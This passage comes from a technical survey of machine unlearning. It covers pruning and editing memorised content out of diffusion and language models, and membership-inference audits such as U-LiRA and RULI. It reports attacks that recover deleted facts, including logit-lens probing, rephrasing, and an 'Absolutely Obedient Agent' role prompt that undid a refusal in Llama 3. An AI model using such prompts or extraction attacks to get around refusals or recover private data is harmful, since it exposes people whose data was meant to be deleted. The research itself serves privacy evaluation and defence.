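One objection is that nobody can type an optimised embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues found no relation between these embeddings and meaningful text. UnlearnDiffAtk, an existing attack that searches for real prompts, recovered none of the images when they ran it on the pruned models.

For a company that runs a model on its own servers and accepts only text, this is a fairly strong defence of pruning. But another attack might find a prompt that this one missed, and after NeMo, one in five images still came back from its original prompt. Such a company may not need to prune, though. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, accept that memorised images may remain in the weights and steer generation away from them instead.

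The objection is much weaker once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can then switch off a safeguard that works during generation, or enter an embedding directly. They would still need the original image to run DORI, so they would gain no new picture from it. However, Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that a quick recovery could be evidence that the image was in the training data, since DORI recovers memorised images much faster than others. This would matter to a patient whose scan a developer had promised to delete.

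### Newer models

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model. Developers have since removed more duplicates from their training data, which reduces copying and leaves researchers with few examples to test. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion v2. Kowalczuk and colleagues later found 32 clear cases in v2.0, enough to repeat the main test but too few to estimate percentages precisely.

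The results may therefore not carry over to newer generators, which also differ in design. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a pruning method for diffusion transformers, a more recent kind of network. To reduce the model's capacity for memorising, the method removes the attention heads that contribute least when little noise is left, then trains the model further. It does not look for the weights behind particular images. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not test this method, so their results don't show whether it removes images or hides them.

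## Editing chosen facts and strings out of a language model

Researchers developed model editing mainly to correct outdated facts in language models without retraining, and later adapted it to delete facts and private strings. Most edits change the model's answer to a particular question by adding a calculated correction to one or a few of its weight matrices, rather than by setting weights to zero as pruning does.

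### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Each feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. The first turns a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, into neuron activations. The second turns the activations into an output, which the model adds to the hidden state. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that the block works like a lookup table, with the activations as a key and the output as the value stored under that key.

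Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix, W, as the store:

value = W × key

When a model reads "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key represents the Space Needle and the value encodes what the model associates with it, including Seattle. The model uses the same matrix for every other subject, so no entry is specific to one fact. Even a fact stored in a single layer may share all of that layer's weights with other facts.

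Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which layers matter for recalling facts. They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts that it recalled correctly and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers accounted for most of this recovery.

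### Deriving ROME's update

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), replaces the value stored under one key while disturbing the other values as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and the columns of V their values. Assume that training has made W the best fit, the matrix with the smallest total squared error between WK and V. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

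W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

The matrix C describes how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that has the smallest error on the old pairs but gives exactly the new value v for the chosen key k, so that Ŵk = v. This condition adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the old values:

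(Ŵ − W) C = Λ kᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The numerator is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix gives now. The correction is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. The developer needs only C, not the old keys and values. Meng and colleagues estimated C by running Wikipedia text through the model.

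The developer still has to choose k and v. For k, ROME places the subject's name after 50 random beginnings of a text and averages the activations at the name's last token. For v, it keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for an output that makes the model predict the new answer. The search includes a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit changes its city.

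### A two-dimensional example

Let W have the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and let the store hold two keys. Key a = (1, 0) has the value (3, 0), and key b = (0, 1) has the value (1, 2). The developer wants to replace a's value with (1, 1).

With these two keys, C is the identity matrix, so Λ is (1, 1) − (3, 0) = (−2, 1). The update adds Λ to the first column of W, so the rows of W become (1, 1) and (1, 2). Key a now gives (1, 1), and key b still gives (1, 2).

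A third key, c = (0.8, 0.6), represents a subject similar to a's. It gave (3, 1.2) before the edit and gives (1.4, 2) afterwards. Because c overlaps with a, the edit unintentionally moved its output by 80% of Λ.

If c had been among the stored keys, C would have had the rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36), and ROME would have made a different correction. The output for c would have moved by 59% of Λ, and the output for b by 35% in the opposite direction. The total squared disturbance, in units of Λ, would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.47, but the output for b would no longer have stayed unchanged. A real layer has thousands of dimensions for separating its keys, but it also has far more keys.

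Meng and colleagues measured this kind of side effect with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of rephrased ones. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable than the new one 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before the edits.

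Each edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit. This is a serious gap for deletion, because someone can ask for the same information starting from the landmark or the city.

### MEMIT

ROME's equations handle one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended them to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the two methods share an objective, but ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimises the error on it, along with the error on the old values. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the differences between the desired and current values, the correction is

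Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count relative to the new ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would move a's value only halfway to its target, from (3, 0) to (2, 0.5).

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to make a sixth of the required change, layer 4 to make a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which it edits to make all the rest. After each edit, it runs the model again to measure how far the hidden state has moved.

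After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, falling from 27.0% to 26.6%. After ROME made 10,000 edits one after another, the model gave the new answer for 21.0% of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

That comparison favours MEMIT because it edited all the facts at once, whereas deletion requests arrive one by one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Answers about similar subjects got steadily worse, as they had with ROME, but MEMIT lost just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

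### Turning an edit into a deletion

ROME and MEMIT both work by writing in a new answer, and a deletion request doesn't provide one. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, compared several alternatives. A neutral target teaches the model to reply "dummy" or "I don't know". Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer without naming a replacement. Error injection writes in a false answer, which would hardly be acceptable in practice but is the usual way to test editing methods.

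Editing toward neutral targets worked by the usual measures. ROME raised the target's probability on GPT-J by more than 90% of the possible increase, and accuracy on randomly chosen facts fell by less than one percentage point. Patil and colleagues then tried to recover the deleted answers.

They count an attack as successful if the answer is among 20 candidates, because an attacker might be able to try 20 passwords, or harass someone at 20 possible email addresses. A person who had asked a company to delete their home address could also reasonably complain if the model reliably included it in a list of 20.

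Two attacks read the hidden layers with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. One attack takes the four most probable tokens from each of five layers. The other takes, from each of ten pairs of neighbouring layers, the two tokens whose probabilities rise most from one layer to the next.

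The third attack needs no access to the weights. A separate model rewrites the question in four ways, and the attacker samples five answers to each version.

The tests used facts with one-token answers that the model knew before the edit. On 587 CounterFact facts and GPT-J, the attacks recovered these shares of the deleted answers:

| Editor and objective | Most probable tokens in hidden layers | Rising tokens in hidden layers | Rephrased questions |
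|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, neutral target | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| ROME, fact erasure | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| ROME, maximum entropy | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| ROME, rephrased questions included | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |
| MEMIT, neutral target | 67.1% | 72.6% | 49.3% |
| MEMIT, fact erasure | 39.2% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 34.2% | 39.0% | 50.8% |

On a second set of questions, zsRE, the attack on the most probable tokens recovered 89% of the answers after MEMIT edits with a neutral target. MEMIT's results may look worse partly because its edits were weaker. On CounterFact with a neutral target, MEMIT achieved 88% of the possible change in probability, while ROME achieved almost all of it.

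One of Patil and colleagues' defences, the maximum-entropy objective, makes the model's predictions at many hidden layers as uncertain as possible. Used with ROME, it nearly stopped both attacks that read those layers, but it had no effect on attacks that rephrased the question.

Adding rephrased questions to the edit also failed to stop attacks that reword the question, unless the attacker used exactly the same rewordings, and it made the answer easier to find in the hidden layers. More forceful edits reduced the attack's success but lowered accuracy on similar facts by 27.8 points.

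Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, showed the same pattern. With ROME and a neutral target, the attacks recovered 56% to 63% of answers. The maximum entropy defence cut recovery by the two attacks on hidden layers to 3% and 5%, but the rephrasing attack still recovered 53%. On GPT-2 XL, by contrast, rephrasing recovered only about 5% after the same defence, while the attack on rising tokens still recovered 41%.

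These rates probably overstate how much of each fact survived the edits. A model that never learned where a university is could still put the right country among 20 guesses. CounterFact averages 60 different answers for each type of question, so 20 random guesses from the right list would succeed a third of the time. The published rates don't correct for lucky guesses, and the proper comparison would have been a model retrained without the facts. Luck is less likely to explain the 18% of answers that the attack on rising tokens recovered with a single guess after ROME edits with a neutral target.

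### Privacy neurons

To delete a private string from a model, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, look for the "privacy neurons" that contribute most to the model's prediction of that string and set their activations to zero. This has the same effect as pruning those neurons.

To score a neuron, DEPN raises its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step it measures how quickly the probability of the private string changes, and it adds up the results:

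score = (activation / 20) × (sum of the 20 gradients)

For several strings at once, each string votes for its highest-scoring neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, after training it on emails from the energy company Enron. They measured the exposure of 20 phone numbers that the model had memorised:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true number)

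The rank is the true number's place when the model orders all the possibilities by probability, so each point of exposure halves the list an attacker has to search. Switching off 200 neurons reduced average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78 and hardly affected the model's predictions on other emails. A BERT that had never trained on the Enron emails scored 1.58. The remaining gap of about eight points means that the edited model still ranked the numbers roughly 300 times higher than that model did. (The comparison isn't quite fair, since a retrained model would have seen all the emails except the ones with the private numbers.)

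Switching off 200 random neurons also reduced exposure, by about 3 points compared with DEPN's 6. So roughly half the effect didn't depend on finding the right neurons, which weakens the case that the numbers are stored in a few identifiable places.

DEPN's protection also depended heavily on the prompt. For numbers that followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure after that phrase fell from 12.52 to 9.77. After "My phone number is", it fell only from 13.41 to 12.96, which is little protection. Wu and colleagues still call the method robust because exposure fell for every prompt they tried. With 1,000 private items, switching off 2,000 neurons reduced exposure from 8.32 to 8.03 and made the model noticeably worse at predicting other emails.

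### Projecting out directions

ROME changes a matrix's output for one key. A projection edit stops a whole direction in the matrix's input from affecting its output. The DAMP method in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) uses projection edits to remove classes from image classifiers.

At each layer, DAMP averages the activations for each class. It then takes the average for the forgotten class and subtracts the part that some combination of the other classes' averages can reproduce. What remains, scaled to length 1, is the forget direction q. The edit to the next layer's weights is

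new W = W (I − α q qᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the direction to remove. α is larger in deeper layers, on the grounds that early layers detect simple features that all classes share. It is also larger where the forgotten class is easier to tell from the rest.

Take W from the earlier example, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). Suppose the remaining class averages (0, 1) and the forgotten one (0.8, 0.6). The 0.6 component lies along the remaining class's average, so the forget direction is (1, 0). With α = 1, the rows of W become (0, 1) and (0, 2). The output for the remaining class is still (1, 2), while the output for the forgotten class falls from (3, 1.2) to (0.6, 1.2), which is 0.6 times the remaining class's output.

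Hatami and colleagues report that DAMP came closer to a retrained network than some earlier methods, including SSD, on four image datasets. This result covers only forgetting classes, and SSD did better at that than at forgetting single records. DAMP calculates all the averages once, from the original network, so the directions for deeper layers don't reflect the edits to earlier ones.

### Removing low-curvature directions

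Merullo and colleagues also removed directions to suppress recitation in OLMo 2. Their method applies the idea behind SSD's Fisher importance to combinations of weights.

For each feed-forward matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded two things: A, which describes how the inputs to the matrix vary together, and G, which does the same for the gradients at its output. Each matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, v₁, v₂ and so on for A and u₁, u₂ and so on for G, and each direction has a strength, μ or λ. W is then a sum of simple pieces:

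W = sum over all pairs (i, j) of (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) × uᵢ vⱼᵀ

The approximate curvature of the loss for each piece is λᵢ × μⱼ. The method keeps pieces in order from highest curvature to lowest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If the strengths are 10 and 1 for the outputs and 5 and 1 for the inputs, the four pieces have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. To retain 90% of the total, the method keeps the first two pieces and deletes the others.

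The deleted pieces seem more closely linked to memorised text. In layer 22 of OLMo 2, the lower half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. These are differences of degree, so removing the lower half also affects ordinary text.

The model's worse performance on factual questions and arithmetic is consistent with this explanation. Merullo and colleagues suggest that those tasks rely on specialised directions that few other inputs use. Performance held up when the prompt contained the answer to a factual question and the model only had to find it.

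Curvature editing may be connected to ROME. For a block's second matrix, A measures the same thing as ROME's C. Multiplying by C⁻¹ puts ROME's correction mostly into directions that other keys seldom use, which are among the directions that curvature editing removes. If ordinary training stores facts in a similar way, methods that suppress recitation in general will tend to damage factual knowledge too.

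### Tests on newer models

Two studies from 2025 test deletion methods on more recent language models, but these methods fine-tune the model instead of using ROME, MEMIT or DEPN. The studies' numbers therefore don't apply to edits, though both are relevant to whether suppressing an answer also removes whatever in the model produced it.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, trained Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, to stop answering questions about celebrities. They then calculated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer:

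contribution = activation × (gradient of the answer's probability for that activation)

If training had erased the knowledge, neurons' positive contributions to the answer should have shrunk. With most of the methods tested, the larger change was that other neurons began to contribute negatively to it. Penalizing new negative contributions made the deletion more resistant to further training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tried to recover answers from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and two other models. They scored each reply by how much of the reference answer it contained in the right order. One version of Llama 3 had learned to refuse questions about 30 well-known people, which resembles an edit with a neutral target. This training lowered its score from 0.794 to 0.456, but a prompt asking it to play an "Absolutely Obedient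 Agent" raised it to 0.805.

Another version had undergone gradient ascent on texts about the same people and scored 0.274. The obedience prompt lowered this to 0.157. Chen and colleagues then used a method much like causal tracing. They added noise to the person's name, measured how the activations differed from those for the clean name, and added the difference back while the model generated its answer. This raised the score to 0.538. The two cases suggest that a prompt can easily overcome a refusal, while other kinds of suppression may be detectable only with access to the activations.

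In their results, several versions of Llama 3 scored higher after unlearning than the original model did, even before any attack. For these versions, a high score under attack shows only that the unlearning hadn't worked, not that it had hidden the knowledge.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. On average, edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best when made in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this match also holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

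They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The edits did not work best in the layers where tracing found each fact, although they should have if location matters. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 still changed them.

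One weakness of the headline figure is that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on rephrased questions and similar subjects. They also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact. Across all of these, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

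Causal tracing has defenders, including Hase and colleagues themselves. They think it shows where information about a fact appears as the model processes a prompt, and that this is a different question from where to edit the model. Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, some happen to do so, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

This finding also counts less against the original ROME paper than it may seem. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, in which case edits should work in layers where the fact isn't stored. The finding, like the experiment with randomly chosen regions of a model, undermines the inference that a successful edit shows where the model had stored the fact. Merullo and colleagues agree that memorised text is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely, but find that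 the directions most involved in reciting it are clearest in certain layers.

Overriding an outdated fact is good enough for replacing it, but is a problem for deletion because the layers that held the fact may still hold it. Patil and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When ROME edited layer 6 of GPT-J, the attack on the most probable tokens worked best on layers 17 to 21. This isn't proof, since the logit lens tends to give clearer readings in later layers even in unedited models.

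### A fact and the text that taught it

ROME and MEMIT take a question and a target answer as input. Neither method uses the documents from which the model learned the answer, so the edit can't separate their influence from that of other text. Patil and colleagues chose editing partly for this reason. They see sensitive information as an unwanted output, and doubt that the problem should be framed as removing the influence of particular training examples.

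The two goals can require opposite results. Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove an article that says a politician was born in Lyon. If 50 other articles in the training data mention this, a model retrained without the newspaper's article will still give Lyon as the birthplace. An edit that deletes the birthplace removes something the request didn't cover, and the model may still be able to recite the rest of the article.

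Now suppose the article was the only source. The retrained model would probably guess a plausible city, but a model edited to reply "dummy" reveals that someone wanted the answer removed. A pruned model's nonsense can reveal this too.

ROME deliberately preserves the model's general idea of the politician by penalizing changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". This also preserves anything in that idea that the model learned from the article that the newspaper wants removed.

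## Membership inference tests, weak and strong

Patil and colleagues tried to recover a deleted answer from edited models. Someone who asks a developer to delete a record may care more about whether an outsider can tell that the model trained on it. Membership inference tests this directly, but the result depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

### Accuracy on the forget set

Most studies first compare the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with a retrained model's. This takes little effort, but the two averages can agree even when the models behave very differently on individual examples. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared two fine-tuning methods, GA+ and SCRUB, on CIFAR-10. GA+ trains the network to do worse on the forget set, then repairs it by training on the retain set. SCRUB pushes the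 network's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its other predictions close to the originals.

Accuracy on the forget set differed from the retrained network's by similar amounts after GA+ (7.75 percentage points) and SCRUB (7.5 points). But at a false alarm rate of 1%, an attack detected 22.8% of the most strongly memorised deleted images after GA+ and 8.5% after SCRUB.

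Lower accuracy on the forget set isn't necessarily safer, because over-forgetting can reveal which data someone wanted removed. Suppose a network retrained without one photograph of a dog would still give "dog" a probability of 90%, as it does for most dogs. If the unlearned network gives that photograph only 0.01%, anyone who tests a few hundred dog photographs can pick it out.

In one version of SCRUB, the developer saves copies of the network at several points during unlearning and keeps the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to its error on unseen examples of the same kind. This is only a partial safeguard because it controls the average error, and some examples can still end up with too much error and others with too little.

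### One rule for all examples

The original papers on dampening, L1-sparse training and neuron masking all used population attacks, which apply one decision rule to every example. Liu and colleagues learned the rule from a shadow model. Jia and colleagues learned it from the network's outputs on retained and unseen images, then counted how many deleted images the rule classified as unseen. A deleted image can pass that test if the network's outputs on it differ from those on retained images, even if they also differ from those on unseen images.

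A more direct population attack trains a simple classifier to distinguish forget-set examples from unseen ones by the unlearned model's loss. The tester trains it on half of the forget set and an equal number of unseen examples, then tests it on the remaining examples from both groups. Hayes and colleagues compared several population attacks and found this one the strongest.

### One trained network

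Researchers often train a single network, then run an unlearning method on it several times with different random seeds. This can give a misleading average if the method works much better on some trained networks than on others. Lanyon and colleagues measured how much it matters by training ResNet-18 networks from 75 seeds and unlearning from each network ten times. If a study uses I trained networks and J unlearning runs on each, its average result has the variance

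variance = (1/I) × (T + U/J)

Here T is the variance between trained networks, and U is the variance between runs that start from the same network. Increasing J reduces only the second term.

For the published version of SSD, the variance in accuracy on the remaining classes was about 120 squared percentage points between trained networks (T) and about 40 between unlearning runs on the same network (U), averaged over ten tasks that each removed a whole class. With one trained network and ten unlearning runs, the variance of the average is 120 + 40/10 = 124, a typical error of 11 points. With ten networks and one run on each, it is (120 + 40)/10 = 16, a typical error of 4 points. The second design takes far more computation because training took about 16 minutes on average and SSD 12 seconds.

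After Lanyon and colleagues corrected the program's importance calculation, T for accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 455, equivalent to a spread of about 21 points between networks. Estimating that accuracy to within one point would take about 1,750 trained networks on average. These figures differ greatly between classes, and the researchers had not tuned the corrected version. The corrected loss-free version was far steadier in the same tests, so dampening doesn't have to depend this much on the seed.

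A published result for SSD on a single network may therefore be better or worse than usual by chance. But Lanyon and colleagues measured only accuracy on test images, not how much the success of a membership attack varies.

### Building U-LiRA

Hayes and colleagues built U-LiRA, a per-example attack, by adapting the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) that Carlini and colleagues had developed for ordinary membership inference. LiRA compares models trained on an example with models trained without it, whereas U-LiRA replaces the first group with models that were trained on the example and then unlearned it.

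To test one image, the tester draws a random dataset that includes it, trains a shadow model and runs the unlearning method to remove the image. The tester also trains a second shadow model on the same dataset without the image. Repeating this with many random datasets gives two groups of models. For each model, the tester records the probability p that it gives to the image's correct label, rescaled as

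o = log(p / (1 − p))

The rescaling spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near 1. A probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6, and 0.9999 becomes 9.2.

The tester fits a normal distribution to the values in each group. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation for models that unlearned the image, and μ₀ and σ₀ those for models that never saw it. The tester then runs the image through the model under test, gets its value o, and calculates

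P(unlearned) = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²)]

where N is the height of the normal curve at o. The formula assumes that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. If the result is above one half, the tester guesses that the image was in the original training data.

Suppose the means are 2 for models that unlearned the image and 0 for models that never saw it, both variances are 1, and the model under test gives 1.8. The heights of the two curves at 1.8 are 0.391 and 0.079, so

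P(unlearned) = 0.391 / (0.391 + 0.079) = 0.83

If unlearning had worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the answer would be 0.5 whatever the model's output.

A harder image might have mean outputs of −3 after unlearning and −5 for models that never saw it. Both kinds of model give the correct label a low probability, about 5% and 0.7% respectively. An output of −3.2 is as close to the first mean as 1.8 was in the previous example, so the probability that it came from an unlearned model is again 0.83.

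With a separate cut-off halfway between the means for each image, at 1 for the easy one and −4 for the hard one, the tester would be right 84% of the time on both. With a single cut-off of 1, the tester would still be right 84% of the time on the easy image, but would label the hard one "never seen" nearly every time and be right only half the time. Average accuracy would fall to 67%. A single cut-off of −4 would give the same average, because the tester would nearly always label the easy image "seen". A cut-off of −1.5 would give only 53% on both images. Even the best of these single cut-offs would halve the tester's advantage over chance, from 34 points to 17, although the model's outputs are the same.

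### Results on image classifiers

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. From each network they separately removed 40 random sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned networks for each method. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. Every image had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

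Before unlearning, both the population attack and U-LiRA were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or the L1-sparse method, the two best performers, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over chance was two to three times as large. If the population attack was right 54% of the time, for example, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. Both methods therefore removed a good part of the evidence, but less than the population attack alone would suggest.

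The methods rank similarly under both attacks, so a developer choosing between methods might only need the attack that takes less compute. But the ranking gives little information about how well even the best method protects people.

The average also hides large differences between images. Every method made some deleted images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. Whether a deletion protects someone can also depend partly on the order of the training batches. For one image, Hayes and colleagues made 100 target networks that differed only in this order, then unlearned the image from each. U-LiRA gave the image an average membership probability above 0.9, but in ten of the networks it wrongly classified the image as never having been in the training data.

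These networks probably leak more than a well-trained one would. They reached only 73% accuracy on new images because they were trained on half the usual data, without the altered copies of images that are commonly added to reduce overfitting. Attacks work better when a network's behaviour differs more between training images and new ones.

Hayes and colleagues tested SCRUB, gradient ascent, several kinds of further training, retraining of the last layers, and L1-sparse training. Only L1-sparse training is a weight-level method. They did not test dampening, pruning chosen weights or model editing.

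U-LiRA can also miss traces. It assumes that each group's outputs follow a normal distribution, but unlearning can produce a different shape. On one CIFAR-10 image where the normal distribution fitted badly, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time, and a more flexible distribution raised this to 55.6%. In a made-up example with two separate peaks, the same change raised accuracy from 58% to nearly 80%.

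### Results on PaLM 2

U-LiRA takes too much compute to apply to the full training of a large language model, so Hayes and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on about 1,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 300 invented examples: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of private information such as a woman's salary, and 100 false or hostile answers. The model memorised all 300. They then removed one set of 100, using either gradient ascent on that set or further training on the retained examples.

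With further training, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% on the private information and the false answers. The population attack did much worse and could have led a tester to think that unlearning had worked. For the random strings, the attack was least accurate after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning, because the loss on the strings had risen far above that of a model that had never seen them.

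Unlearning must therefore stop at the right moment, which differs from one example to the next. Hayes and colleagues tried to account for this by dropping a string from the unlearning process once its loss passed the average for models that had never seen it. The loss on many of these strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to do badly on random strings in general. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

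The study's design may exaggerate these figures. The unlearned models had trained on the random strings and false answers and kept them, while the models that had "never seen" the private information had not seen these either. A proper retrained model would also have kept them, so the attack may have partly detected the influence of the strings and answers. The study also had only ten shadow models of each kind, and neither unlearning method used dampening, pruning or editing.

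### Harm to retained examples

Unlearning can make it easier to identify people who did not ask for deletion. Hayes and colleagues compared the membership probability of each retained CIFAR-10 image before and after unlearning. SCRUB and the L1-sparse method each raised this probability for more than half of the images. NegGrad+, which trains the network to do worse on the forget set while doing better on the retain set, raised it for nearly 70%.

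Random changes would also raise the probability for about half the images, so "more than half" is modest evidence by itself. The figure for NegGrad+ is harder to attribute to chance. A plausible cause is that all three methods train further on the retain set, which can make the network overfit to those images. SSD doesn't train further, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

Removing records can also itself increase the risk to people whose records remain, regardless of any further training. In earlier work on ordinary models, Carlini and colleagues found that removing the most exposed examples left others more exposed, which they called the privacy onion effect. An unusual record may stand out more once similar records are gone. The risk can therefore rise even with full retraining.

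Naderloui and colleagues found another kind of harm when they measured accuracy on strongly memorised images in the retain set. On CIFAR-10, a retrained network classified 96.2% of these images correctly. SCRUB reduced this to 70.1% and the L1-sparse method to 45.1%, although their accuracy on the whole retain set was still 97.6% and 94.8%. The L1-sparse method probably loses accuracy on these images because its penalty shrinks weights throughout the network, including those that store unusual images nobody asked to remove.

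### RULI

RULI, an audit method developed by Naderloui and colleagues, separates two questions that U-LiRA mixes. One is whether an attacker with the unlearned model can tell a deleted example from one that was never in the data. The other is whether a tester can tell the unlearned model's output on an example from a retrained model's output.

U-LiRA takes its "never seen" values from retrained models but applies the rule to an unlearned one. If unlearning shifts the model's outputs on all images, those values poorly predict its outputs on an image it was never trained on. For the privacy question, RULI uses shadow models that were never trained on the image but have unlearned other images. It uses retrained models only for the second question, and it fits flexible curves rather than normal distributions.

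RULI also chooses harder examples. Hayes and colleagues deleted random images, most of which a network hardly memorises. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to find the 600 CIFAR-10 images that were easiest to identify as training data and mixed them with 600 of the hardest. These choices made a large difference, as these averages over ten runs show. "Detected" is the share of deleted images that the attack detects at a 1% false alarm rate.

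| Comparison and images | L1-sparse accuracy | L1-sparse detected | SCRUB accuracy | SCRUB detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or never seen: U-LiRA, random images of one class | 50.2% | 0.5% | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| Deleted or never seen: U-LiRA, most memorised | 55.7% | 1.6% | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| Deleted or never seen: RULI, most memorised | 54.4% | 1.4% | 65.5% | 11.8% |
| Unlearned or retrained: RULI, most and least memorised | 81.1% | 23.3% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

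Most of the increase in attack accuracy comes from the choice of images. For SCRUB, switching to memorised images raised U-LiRA's accuracy by 9 points, while replacing U-LiRA with RULI added less than 3. For the L1-sparse method, RULI did slightly worse than U-LiRA on the same images.

The L1-sparse method nearly resists the privacy attack, yet a tester can easily tell its outputs from a retrained network's. Both results fit the method's loss of accuracy on memorised images. If it weakens memorisation in general, deleted images no longer stand out from unseen ones, but the network has also forgotten images that a retrained one would remember. This may satisfy someone whose only concern is that nobody can identify their record, but it does not meet the definition of successful unlearning.

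The first row seems to conflict with the results of Hayes and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for U-LiRA on random images of one class. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA, which may explain some of the gap. Their networks were also at least 88% accurate, compared with 73% in the original study, so they probably overfitted and leaked less.

SCRUB protected strongly memorised images better when the forget set contained only such images than when it also contained typical ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients over a mixed batch corrects the memorised images too little. Real deletion requests are likely to be mixed in this way, so people with unusual records would get the least protection.

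They found similar patterns with a vision transformer fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For the L1-sparse method, RULI distinguished deleted memorised images from unseen ones 57% of the time, and the outputs of unlearned models from those of retrained models at least 66% of the time. They also tested two small language models, but only with fine-tuning methods. Of the weight-level methods, they tested L1-sparse training but not dampening or editing.

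### A per-example audit of dampening

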